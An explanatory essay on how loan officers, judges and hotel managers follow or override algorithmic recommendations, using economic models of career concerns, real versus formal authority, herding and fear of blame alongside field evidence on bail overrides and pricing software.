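# Accountability and career pressure when organisations act on AI recommendations

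## What does it mean to act on an AI recommendation, and who could answer for it?

In many organisations a computer system recommends what to do and a person decides whether to do it. Lenders use systems that predict default, mental health services use systems that predict self-harm, and courts use systems that predict rearrest. As Albright (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a loan officer, therapist or judge usually still makes the final decision. That person may follow the recommendation or depart from it, and others may see which she did, including people who control her pay and prospects. If the decision turns out badly, someone may have to explain it and someone, not necessarily the same person, may have to bear the consequences.

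AI recommendation systems range from tables of points that a clerk could add up by hand to large language models that write out reasons for what they propose. Researchers often call all of them "algorithms". Much of the evidence from courts concerns simple risk scores from the 2010s, so it may not carry over to newer systems.

A baker asks a bank for 10,000 dollars to buy a delivery van. The loan officer's screen shows a 15% probability of default and a recommendation to refuse the loan. She has also met the baker and read a letter from a supermarket that wants to stock his bread. She can refuse the loan or approve it.

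### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The 15% is a prediction, an estimate of how likely an outcome is. The proposed refusal is an AI recommendation, an action that an AI system proposes to a person who has the power to decide otherwise. The officer then makes the decision. If she approves the loan, her decision is an override because it departs from the recommendation.

A recommendation is different from a prediction, though people often confuse them. Albright describes a recommendation as the product of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", which means that somebody chose a rule for turning one into the other. In lending, the rule is usually a cut-off score. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, defines this as the point below which a bank will not extend credit. Each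 bank sets its own cut-off according to the risk it is willing to bear.

Where should the cut-off lie? McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the standard answer. There are two possible mistakes, refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who defaults, and the best cut-off depends only on what each mistake costs:

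cut-off = cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ (cost of a wrongful refusal + cost of a default)

Suppose the baker's bank earns 1,000 dollars if he repays a loan and loses 9,000 if he defaults. Its cut-off is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%, so the system recommends refusal when it estimates his risk of default at 15%. A second bank charges more and takes the van as security, so it earns 2,000 on a good loan and loses 6,000 on a bad one. Its cut-off is 25%, so the same software recommends approving the same baker, though neither bank has made an error. The choice of cut-off can matter just as much in public policy. Albright notes that on the points scale Kentucky's bail courts used from 2011 to 2013, a cut-off of 14 pushed judges towards leniency, whereas a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them towards harshness.

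So the officer can disagree with the recommendation on her screen in two ways. She may think 15% is too high for this baker, given the supermarket's letter, or she may accept the 15% but think her bank is too cautious. The letter is a reason to override because, as the FDIC puts it, an override introduces information that the scoring system does not consider. If she objects only to the bank's caution, she is disputing a policy her employer has already settled, and she will find an override harder to defend.

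Organisations also differ in how much of this they show the decision-maker, the person who formally makes or approves the decision. Albright's spectrum runs from no algorithmic information, to a prediction alone, to a prediction with a recommendation, to a rule that decides the outcome without a person. Some banks mix these, using what the FDIC describes as cut-off bands, ranges of scores within which a human does an additional review of the applicant. If the baker's bank deleted the second line from the screen, the officer would still know about the 15%, but she would have no recommendation to follow or reject.

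### The parties and what they can know

At least five parties have a part in the baker's loan.

| Party | In the example | Controls | Can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The loan officer | Whether this loan goes out | The baker's papers and the score, seldom how the score arose |
| Line manager | Her head of lending | Her appraisal, her caseload, the effort an override takes | Her record of overrides and of defaults |
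| Deployer | The bank, which uses the system in its own decisions | The choice of system, the cut-off, the rules for overrides | Results across all its loans |
| Vendor | The firm that builds or sells the system | The formula, its training data, its updates | How the score arises, less about this bank's customers |
| Person affected | The baker | What he puts in his application | His own circumstances, seldom the cut-off |

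The gaps in the last column matter more than they may seem to. According to the FDIC, vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas or assumptions, and typically give the bank an independent party's validation report instead. Vendors can also lack information that the bank has. For example, a credit bureau's chart might imply that one in 20 borrowers with a given score will go bad, while a particular bank finds that five in 20 do. The bureau can't detect this from its general chart, but the bank can by tracking its own loans, and the FDIC expects it to do so and to recalibrate.

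If the officer approves the loan and the baker defaults, the mistake is plain, but if she refuses him, no one learns whether he would have repaid. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, observes that this asymmetry holds for bail as well as loans and may push decision-makers towards harshness.

The officer in this story has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and whoever has the information usually has it. An officer who has four minutes per file and cannot see the reasons behind the 15% may have little real authority.

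### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability have different meanings, though everyday speech treats them as near synonyms. Responsibility is the judgement that an outcome is properly attributed to a person or organisation. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty.

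They can differ, as a known quirk of credit scoring shows. When a lender does not report a customer's credit limit to the credit bureaus, a scoring model might use the customer's highest past balance instead. The FDIC warns that this can make him look close to his limit and lower his score. Imagine that the vendor adds this substitution in an update without telling the bank. The baker has always used his credit sparingly, but his estimated default probability is now 15% when it should be 5%. The officer has no way to spot the error, and she refuses him. He loses the supermarket contract and complains.

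Responsibility here falls mainly on the vendor, which introduced the fault and kept quiet about it. Accountability falls on the officer, because her name is on the refusal and her manager calls her in to explain it. If local law requires only lenders to compensate applicants they refuse on false data, liability falls on the bank. If the file had contained a statement showing the baker's true credit limit and the officer had not opened it, some of the responsibility would shift to her, but the bank's liability need not change.

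Official documents do not always keep to these distinctions. The FDIC writes that a bank's management is "ultimately responsible" for making sure that validation is adequate, even when outsiders do the work. Examiners will question managers about this, so the FDIC's meaning is closer to accountability.

### Career concerns

The officer would have reason to care how her decision looks even if nobody ever sued or complained. Her employer cannot observe her ability directly, so it infers it from her actions and their results, and pays and promotes her accordingly. Career concerns are the wish to appear able to present and future employers, when that wish affects what a person does now.

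*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) set out the standard model of career pressure. In the model, a manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and neither he nor the market knows his talent at the outset. No contract ties his pay to results, and employers pay him in advance what they expect him to produce. A good result today raises what they expect tomorrow, so he works harder to seem more talented. Employers foresee this and allow for it, so the extra effort doesn't mislead them, but he cannot ease off because they would take a weaker result as a sign of weaker talent. The pressure is greatest early in a career, when employers know least about the manager's talent. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

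The second half of *Managerial Incentive Problems* turns from effort, where career concerns are benign, to the choice of which risks to take, where they can do harm. Suppose an employer thinks it 50% likely that a manager is talented, and that talented managers succeed with 80% of their projects and the others with 40%. These figures are invented to illustrate Holmstrom's reasoning. A success raises the employer's estimate to 67% and a failure cuts it to 25%, but the average, weighted by how often each happens, is still 50%. Investing therefore puts the manager's reputation at risk without improving it on average. If he dislikes risk and his pay follows his reputation, he would rather report that he found no project worth backing, however profitable one might have been for the firm. In a version where the manager cannot prove what he knows about the project, he never invests, even if he is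 indifferent to risk.

For a loan officer, only approving the baker is a test of this kind, because a refused loan cannot default. She may therefore turn down a loan she believes in. Holmstrom adds that such a manager prefers projects whose failure he could blame on outside causes. His model does not include machine advice, but it extends naturally to such advice. If the system recommends approval, the officer approves, and the baker defaults, she can point to the recommendation. Albright calls this reputational cover, meaning protection from blame because the decision matched a recommendation.

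### Two biases and a puzzle

Psychologists were studying how people respond to machine advice well before economists considered the role of careers, and they found that people rely on it both too much and too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. The officer commits the first kind if she refuses the baker on a faulty score without checking it against the papers in front of her, and the second if she misses a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

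Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with simple statistical models. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster, because they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake. Participants were playing for a few dollars and had no employer to impress, so career concerns can hardly explain their choices. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) uses the name algorithm appreciation for the opposite reaction, in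 which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a human.

People can avoid trusting an algorithm too much without trusting it too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make this point in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study that compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each participant identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, though the researchers call their findings limited. They also note that aversion to algorithms can lead to deaths. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but according to the paper, the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft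 down.

Concern for reputation may also push people towards the recommendation, though the direction is not obvious. McLaughlin and Spiess suppose that a decision-maker faces extra personal consequences, such as an audit or a public outcry, for a mistake made against the system's advice. Say the officer weighs the supermarket's letter together with the score and puts the baker's risk at 8%. That is under the bank's 10% cut-off, and on average the loan would earn the bank 200 dollars. But if a default after an override would hurt her as much as a further 5,000 dollars of loss, her private cut-off drops to 1,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 7%, and she refuses the loan. Banks also have their own reasons to keep overrides rare. The FDIC tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" with them and to expect managers to review how overridden loans perform, which also creates a record of an officer's overrides.

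Concern for her reputation could instead push the officer away from the recommendation. If she always follows it, her manager has little reason to think that the bank needs her. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) builds a model in which workers override good advice because an override can signal skill. Holmstrom had raised a similar possibility, that a manager who knows his employer undervalues him might take risks to prove himself, which would make risk-taking itself a sign of talent.

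Both pressures could act on the same officer in the same week, and an observer could not tell from her decisions alone which one prevailed. She may refuse an application because she agrees with the score, follows it without checking, or wants protection from blame. She may approve one because of the supermarket's letter, because she dislikes algorithms, or because she wants to be noticed.

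## How do AI recommendations gain authority, and is it deserved?

The loan officer with four minutes per file has the right to decide, but she may follow the score on her screen in most cases. Economists studied this gap between formal and real authority among people before AI systems were involved. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) points out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

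### Why an uninformed superior approves

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first. At least one would do so much damage that neither would pick blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. The subordinate then proposes a project and the superior decides.

If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best, whatever he has proposed. If she has learned nothing and he knows everything, she can pick at random and risk the damaging project, do nothing and gain nothing, or approve his proposal. He chose it to suit himself, but on average it also benefits her, so she approves it. This gives him real authority, even though she could have overruled him.

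How much she loses by this depends on how closely their interests match. Suppose her favourite project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is above 0 and no higher than 1. If E is the chance that she knows what the projects are worth and e is the chance that he does, her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

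The loan officer is in the superior's position, and the scoring system is in the subordinate's. In an invented example, she has time to understand 20% of her files properly, and the system has useful information on 90% of them. She decides 20% of the loans on her own judgement. On another 72% (80% × 90%), she follows the recommendation because she has nothing better to go on. The bank's rules give her authority over every loan, but the system has real authority over almost three-quarters of them.

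A superior who approves a proposal without being informed need not be lazy. In the model, approval is her best option, and any fault lies in whatever kept her uninformed. Aghion and Tirole mention too many tasks and too little time. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A superior also investigates less when she trusts the proposer's aims and when the proposer tends to be well informed. A good scoring system therefore gives the officer less reason to read the supermarket's letter.

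### Who should have the last word?

Unlike a subordinate, a scoring system has no interests of its own, though the people who design it do. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that must give the final say to either a worker or an AI. The AI finds the best option for the organisation with some probability, and searching takes no extra effort. The worker has to make an effort to learn about the options, and would then choose the one she likes best.

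A person working with an AI will investigate the options herself only if doing so can change the outcome. If the AI makes the final decision, what she learns matters only when the AI has found nothing. If she makes it, what she learns also matters when the AI has found something, because she can choose the option she prefers instead. She therefore investigates more when the decision is hers. In both cases she investigates less as the AI gets better, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

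The table applies their formulas to one set of invented figures. The organisation gains 100 from its best option and 90 from the worker's favourite. The worker gains 1 from her favourite and 0.8 from the organisation's best option. Learning about the options with probability e reduces her payoff by e²/2. If the AI succeeds with probability E, she chooses e = 1 − 0.8E when she makes the final decision and e = 1 − E when the AI does.

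| AI finds the best option | Worker decides: chance she knows the options | Worker decides: organisation's gain | AI decides: chance she knows the options | AI decides: organisation's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 74 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% of the time | 36% | 83.6 | 20% | 83.6 |
| 90% of the time | 28% | 90 | 10% | 90.9 |
| Always | 20% | 98 | 0% | 100 |

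Without an AI, the worker looks into everything and the organisation gains 90. An AI that succeeds half the time lowers this to 74, because the worker now knows the options in only 60% of cases and the AI doesn't make up for the loss. If she still makes the final decision, the AI must succeed 90% of the time for the organisation to break even.

An organisation might reasonably choose a less reliable AI than it could have. It might even choose what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic AI", which proposes options the worker dislikes so that she investigates in order to avoid them. But if the worker's effort responds little to the quality of the AI, or if her interests are far enough from the organisation's, a better AI always helps.

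The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it. Its basic version also assumes that the AI makes no proposal when it has failed to find the best option. But a credit-scoring system gives every applicant a score, even when it has little useful information about them. An officer who has stopped investigating would have no way of telling which scores were based on little information.

### Clicks, memos and records

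An organisation can give recommendations real authority by making them easier to follow, as well as by basing them on better information. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied pricing software at nine hotels, using millions of recommended prices. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to set their own prices they had to open other screens and type them in. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommended change exceeded 10% of the current price.

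Some of the copied prices were presumably good, so the one-click button doesn't fully explain why managers copied them. But the managers' inaction suggests that convenience mattered a great deal. They changed the price of a given room and date only about once a month, while the software updated its recommendations four times as often. Although the recommendation was the default way to change a price, a busy manager's default was to leave the old price in place, which took no clicks.

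An organisation can also ask people to justify rejecting an AI recommendation without asking them to justify accepting one. Aghion and Tirole describe something similar, which they call "contingent delegation". A subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior can stop him later, but only at a loss. She steps in when letting him continue would lose more than stopping him, and otherwise lets a worse project stand. Requiring a memo to reject a recommendation should work in much the same way, though Aghion and Tirole did not have paperwork in mind.

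If the officer puts the baker's risk of default at 8%, his loan is worth 200 dollars to the bank on average. If writing the memo to override the system's refusal takes time worth 300 dollars, she lets the refusal stand. If she puts his risk at 5%, the loan is worth 500 dollars and she writes the memo. She therefore follows the recommendation in close cases, even if nobody would penalise her for an override. Anyone who counts how often officers agreed with the system will overestimate how often they thought it was right.

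A recommendation also leaves a record that a manager can check people's decisions against. This might push the loan officer towards agreement, but it can also make people hostile to the whole system. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites two studies based on close observation at work, Sarah Brayne's of Los Angeles police officers and Angèle Christin's of prosecutors and judges. In both, people resisted the new tools because they felt threatened by how the tools could monitor their performance and narrow their discretion.

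### Advice that people cannot question

In a field experiment at a large fashion company, employees followed a system less readily when they could see how it worked. The experiment, reported by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school.

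For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine learning model that was hard to understand and used 16 weeks of data as well as sales promotions and holidays. Both sometimes contradicted the employees' first judgement. The employees accepted the model's recommendations more often. Where the two systems performed about equally well, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

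The researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these stocking decisions. When the simple rule produced a strange number, employees made up a story about how it had gone wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because employees understood the process less well than they thought. They couldn't make up such stories about the machine learning model. When they were unsure about it, they were also reassured that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

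The experiment does not isolate the effect of being unable to question a system, because the two models also differed in their data, their complexity and colleagues' involvement in them. The researchers attribute the result to a combination of all these factors. Employees also saw the conditions as highly uncertain. Even so, their acceptance of the opaque model is a little worrying. They followed it partly because they could not find fault with it, and they would have been just as unable to do so if it had been wrong.

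People may choose not to look at the explanation for an AI recommendation. Recruiting News Network, a trade site, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, and the answer might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many declined the explanation, most often when their own bonus depended on repayment.

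### Do overrides improve decisions?

People can come to accept a recommendation in all these ways even if it is poor. Testing whether they should follow it requires comparing the results of their overrides with what would have happened had they followed it, and some of those outcomes never occur. For example, a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted on the loan, and a court can't observe whether a defendant it detained would have missed a court date.

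*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. The tool scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges often overrode it for both low-scoring and high-scoring defendants.

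A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at spotting risk, so the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The misconduct rate among the defendants she releases will match the algorithm's if she overrode it only to release more or fewer people. If she overrode it because she disagreed about who was dangerous, the gap between the two rates shows whether she was right.

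The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers can estimate this because cases reach judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 70% of the defendants whose scores fall below a particular cut-off and sees misconduct among 12% of those released. A second judge releases 80% and sees 13%, and a third releases 90% and sees 14%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15% if the algorithm had released the whole group. The researchers repeat the exercise for many cut-offs so that they have a comparison for every judge, and they allow for sampling error before counting how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

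On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have had less misconduct by choosing their overrides at random. The estimates depend on extending a line beyond the data, but the researchers found similar results when they drew the line differently or calculated upper and lower bounds instead. The results also held for missed court dates alone, for new crimes alone and for different groups of defendants.

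This is strong evidence against most of these judges, at least by the legal standard for bail, which requires them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct and forbids them to pursue other objectives. Many jobs have no such clear aim. A hiring manager might override a system because she wants a team with varied skills, and a comparison based on one measure of performance would count that as a mistake. The bail tool was also a risk score for one well-defined outcome, so the same result may not hold for a language model that advises on open-ended questions.

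### The judges who did better

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court administrator could not have identified them by counting overrides. They also had similar politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

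The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that was not in the file. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the file alone. The better judges outperformed this algorithm, which suggests that whatever else they noticed in court was useful. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

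The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which are more predictive. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they gave more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release.

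The researchers describe this part of their evidence as suggestive, but it fits the baker's case. The supermarket's letter is about him, whereas the officer would learn almost nothing about him from office talk about another baker who defaulted last week.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Overrides also disappoint outside the courts. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. The finding concerns managers' overall records, so some of their individual overrides may still have been right. Doctors show a similar pattern with written guidelines, which involve no AI. Abaluck and co-authors (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and co-authors (2022) found that doctors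 and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

Skilled people do not necessarily make better decisions when they are given a prediction. Agarwal and co-authors (2023) studied professional radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make a correct decision more likely on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. The algorithm did not propose an action, so each radiologist still had to work out how to combine its predictions with her own view.

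Human involvement does not always do harm. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from a banker and an AI working together. Its findings on the quality of advice went against the fear that people override AI inefficiently.

More recently, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reported an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which some analysts received lists of cases from their managers and others from an algorithm. When the algorithm took over from the managers, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The researchers also gave some cases a suggested completion date, chosen at random, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. Because the algorithm replaced the managers rather than advising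 them, the 5-point fall measures the value of their discretion, which was greater in this agency than that of the average bail judge.

Overrides can affect racial disparities as well as accuracy. Pruss describes research on a Pennsylvania tool for screening reports of child neglect, where staff reduced the racial disparity that the algorithm would have produced on its own. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew.

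### A tool that judges ignored

Some recommendations never gain authority. In 2020 Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool that it had spent nearly a decade developing. The tool used facts such as age and prior convictions to estimate whether an offender would be reconvicted within three years of leaving prison. It was meant to help judges find people who could receive alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges routinely ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The state sentencing commission's initial analysis also found that the tool had no effect.

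Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, but even enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed this tool. Many judges worried about racial bias, though distrust of algorithms was not the main reason for dismissing it. After years of public opposition, the commission had removed the tool's most controversial parts, including the risk scores. The tool now only suggested that judges order "additional information" about offenders at low or high risk, usually a report by a probation officer. In many counties judges could learn what was in these reports by talking to the defendant, and in some counties the reports already contained a different risk assessment. Ordering a report could take 60 days, which a person facing a short sentence might spend in jail.

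Some judges did not know where to find the recommendation. One wondered whether it would arrive as an email or "a winter weather alert".

This outcome fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior follows a proposal because it contains information she lacks. These judges thought the tool offered them none. It had official backing, but following it was no easier than ignoring it, and the commission's campaign to explain it had collapsed at the start of the pandemic. People therefore do not necessarily defer to a system just because an organisation has installed it.

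### Recommendations that exaggerate

The hotel-pricing software raises a different doubt, because its recommendations may not be its best estimates. The company that designed it advertises how much clients' revenues rise after they sign up, so both the company and the hotels want the hotels to earn more. But changing prices is a chore for a busy manager, so she does it less often than the designer would like. A larger recommended change is more likely to get her attention, so the designer has a reason to exaggerate.

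Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software overstates price changes by a factor of 1.2 across the hotels, ranging from 1.05 at one hotel to 1.5 at another. If the best price for a room has risen from 100 dollars to 110, the software recommends about 112, and a manager who clicks to accept will charge about 2 dollars too much. The researchers infer this from a model of how the designer and the managers respond to each other, not from the software's code, so the exact factor depends on the model being right.

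The managers seem to discount the recommended prices. When they set a price by hand, a 1% change in the recommended price was associated with a change of only 0.72% in the price they chose. Taken alone, that would imply exaggeration by a factor of 1.39. The researchers estimate a lower factor because managers mostly set prices by hand when their own information contradicts the software, which also weakens the link between the two prices.

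The estimates suggest that less human control would improve pricing. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the expected loss from bad pricing by only 1 to 2%. Letting the software set prices directly would reduce it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often, and 10% from removing the exaggeration, which would no longer serve any purpose. The hotels would lose their managers' knowledge of local demand, which Garcia and colleagues find was potentially very precise but rarely used.

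## Does fear of blame make people follow the recommendation?

A hotel manager who accepts a poor price costs her employer a few dollars, and probably nobody asks her about it. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may have to defend herself in the newspapers if he commits a crime. She might therefore detain him even when she thinks the algorithm is wrong, because she would be blamed less for a mistake if she had followed the advice. Economists described a similar motive among managers before AI recommendations were common.

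### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers sometimes copy each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is wasteful for society, but it can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations in the labour market.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each receives a private hint about whether the investment will pay off. Able managers receive hints that are usually right and weak managers receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. The second manager sees what the first one did before deciding. Everyone then learns whether the investment paid off, and employers revise their opinion of both managers, which is all the managers care about.

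The argument assumes that two able managers always receive the same hint. *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, describes able managers as observing "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011). So if two managers disagree, at least one of them must be weak.

The table applies the model to invented figures. Half of managers are able, an able manager's hint is right 80% of the time, and the investment is as likely to pay off as not. Each entry is the probability employers would give that the second manager is able, if they assumed that both managers had followed their hints. Their starting estimate is 50%.

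| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone lowers a person's reputation by 37 percentage points, compared with 4 when others are wrong too. Being right alone raises it by only 3 points, because the disagreement still counts against them.

Suppose the first manager declines to invest and the second receives a good hint. The two hints cancel out, so the second manager thinks the investment has a 50% chance of paying off. His reputation will average 33% if he follows his own hint and about 56% if he copies the first manager, so he copies. Employers who understand this will learn nothing from his decision and will leave his reputation at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%.

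Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment published under the same title, showed that managers may copy each other even if able managers' hints are independent. Suppose an investment starts with a 60% chance of paying off. The first manager receives a good hint and invests, and the second receives a bad one. The hints again cancel out, so the chance is still 60%, and the second manager invests because he will probably look right. If the investment earns 1 million dollars when it succeeds and loses 2 million when it fails, it loses 200,000 dollars on average. He still invests because his reputation depends on how often he is right, not on how much his mistakes cost his employer.

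### Is an AI system like a colleague?

The loan officer resembles the second manager in several ways. She sees the recommendation before she decides, and her head of lending can later compare her decision with the recommendation and the result. If she approves a loan on the system's advice and the borrower defaults, the head of lending may conclude that the file would have misled anyone. If all the bank's officers use the same system, following it also means she will tend to make the same mistakes as her colleagues.

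The pressure to agree with an AI recommendation could be even stronger than the pressure to agree with a colleague. If employers in Scharfstein and Stein's model were certain that the first manager was able, any disagreement would prove that the second was weak, even if he turned out to be right. An officer whose bank has complete faith in its scoring system is in much the same position.

But the officer often has information that the system lacks, such as the supermarket's letter, so her manager should expect an able officer to disagree with the system sometimes. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which develops a model and tests it on stock analysts, predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. It predicts less when the decision-maker already has a high reputation, because that reputation gives her confidence in her own information and protects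 her after a bad outcome. By this reasoning, an officer has more to fear from overriding the system if she works only from the file than if she visits bakeries, and more to fear if she is a new recruit than if she already has a high reputation.

The comparison also fails because the first manager didn't advise the second, so the second has nobody else to blame. Employers judge both of them from the record. An AI recommendation has the bank's approval, because the bank chose the system and the cut-off. The officer can say that she did what her employer proposed, and this may protect her even if nobody changes their opinion of her ability. Reputational cover is therefore broader than the effect in the herding model.

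Finally, people may copy a decision because they learn something from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding and note that it can occur without any concern for reputation. Learning something from an AI recommendation is also the ordinary good reason to follow it, so a test of whether people follow it out of fear of blame has to rule this explanation out.

### Putting a price on blame

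McLaughlin and Spiess leave aside what employers infer about ability and add a penalty for blame directly, as with the loan officer whose private cut-off fell from 10% to about 7%. A bail judge's safe option is to detain the defendant, which results in a loss of c_I if he would have behaved on release. The risky option is to release him. If he then commits misconduct, the loss is c_II, and the judge alone bears a further loss of Δ_II if the algorithm had recommended detention.

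Suppose c_I is 1, c_II is 3 and Δ_II is 4. The judge then faces these costs:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendant would behave | Defendant would not behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Detain | 1 | 0 |
| Detain | Release | 0 | 7 |
| Release | Detain | 1 | 0 |
| Release | Release | 0 | 3 |

Let p be her estimate of the risk of misconduct, including whatever she has learned from the recommendation. Without the extra cost, she follows the same cut-off rule as the baker's bank and releases him if

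p ≤ c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II) = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

If the algorithm has recommended detention, a mistaken release costs her 7 instead of 3, so she releases him only if

p ≤ c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) = 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5%

Fear of blame therefore changes her decision about defendants whose risk she estimates at between 12.5% and 25%. For example, the algorithm might recommend detaining a man because his file suggests a 40% risk. In court, his employer promises to drive him to every hearing, and the judge lowers her estimate to 20%. Society's average loss would be 0.6 if she released him and 0.8 if she detained him, so she should release him. But her own loss from releasing him would be 1.4, so she detains him. She would have made the same decision if the employer had never come to court.

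Fear of blame removes little of the recommendation's benefit in an example from McLaughlin and Spiess. The judge and the algorithm each hold a private number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The judge sees her own number and the algorithm's recommendation, which is to detain if its number is above one half. With the costs above, their formulas imply an average loss to society of 0.375 per case if the judge works alone. The recommendation cuts this to 0.188 if she has no fear of blame, and to 0.195 if she does. If she were so fearful that she never overrode a recommendation to detain, the loss would be 0.219, which is still lower than without the recommendation.

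So fear of blame wastes only a small part of the benefit in this example, where the algorithm has as much information as the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none, using a case where the extra penalties are very high and the algorithm has much less information than the person using it. The risk is greatest for organisations that punish people for overriding a poor system. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending the safe option less often and sometimes withholding the recommendation.

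Fear of being blamed for an override can also improve decisions if the decision-maker's priorities were wrong to begin with. A loan officer who earns a commission on every loan may be too willing to lend, and this fear would then bring her closer to what the bank wants.

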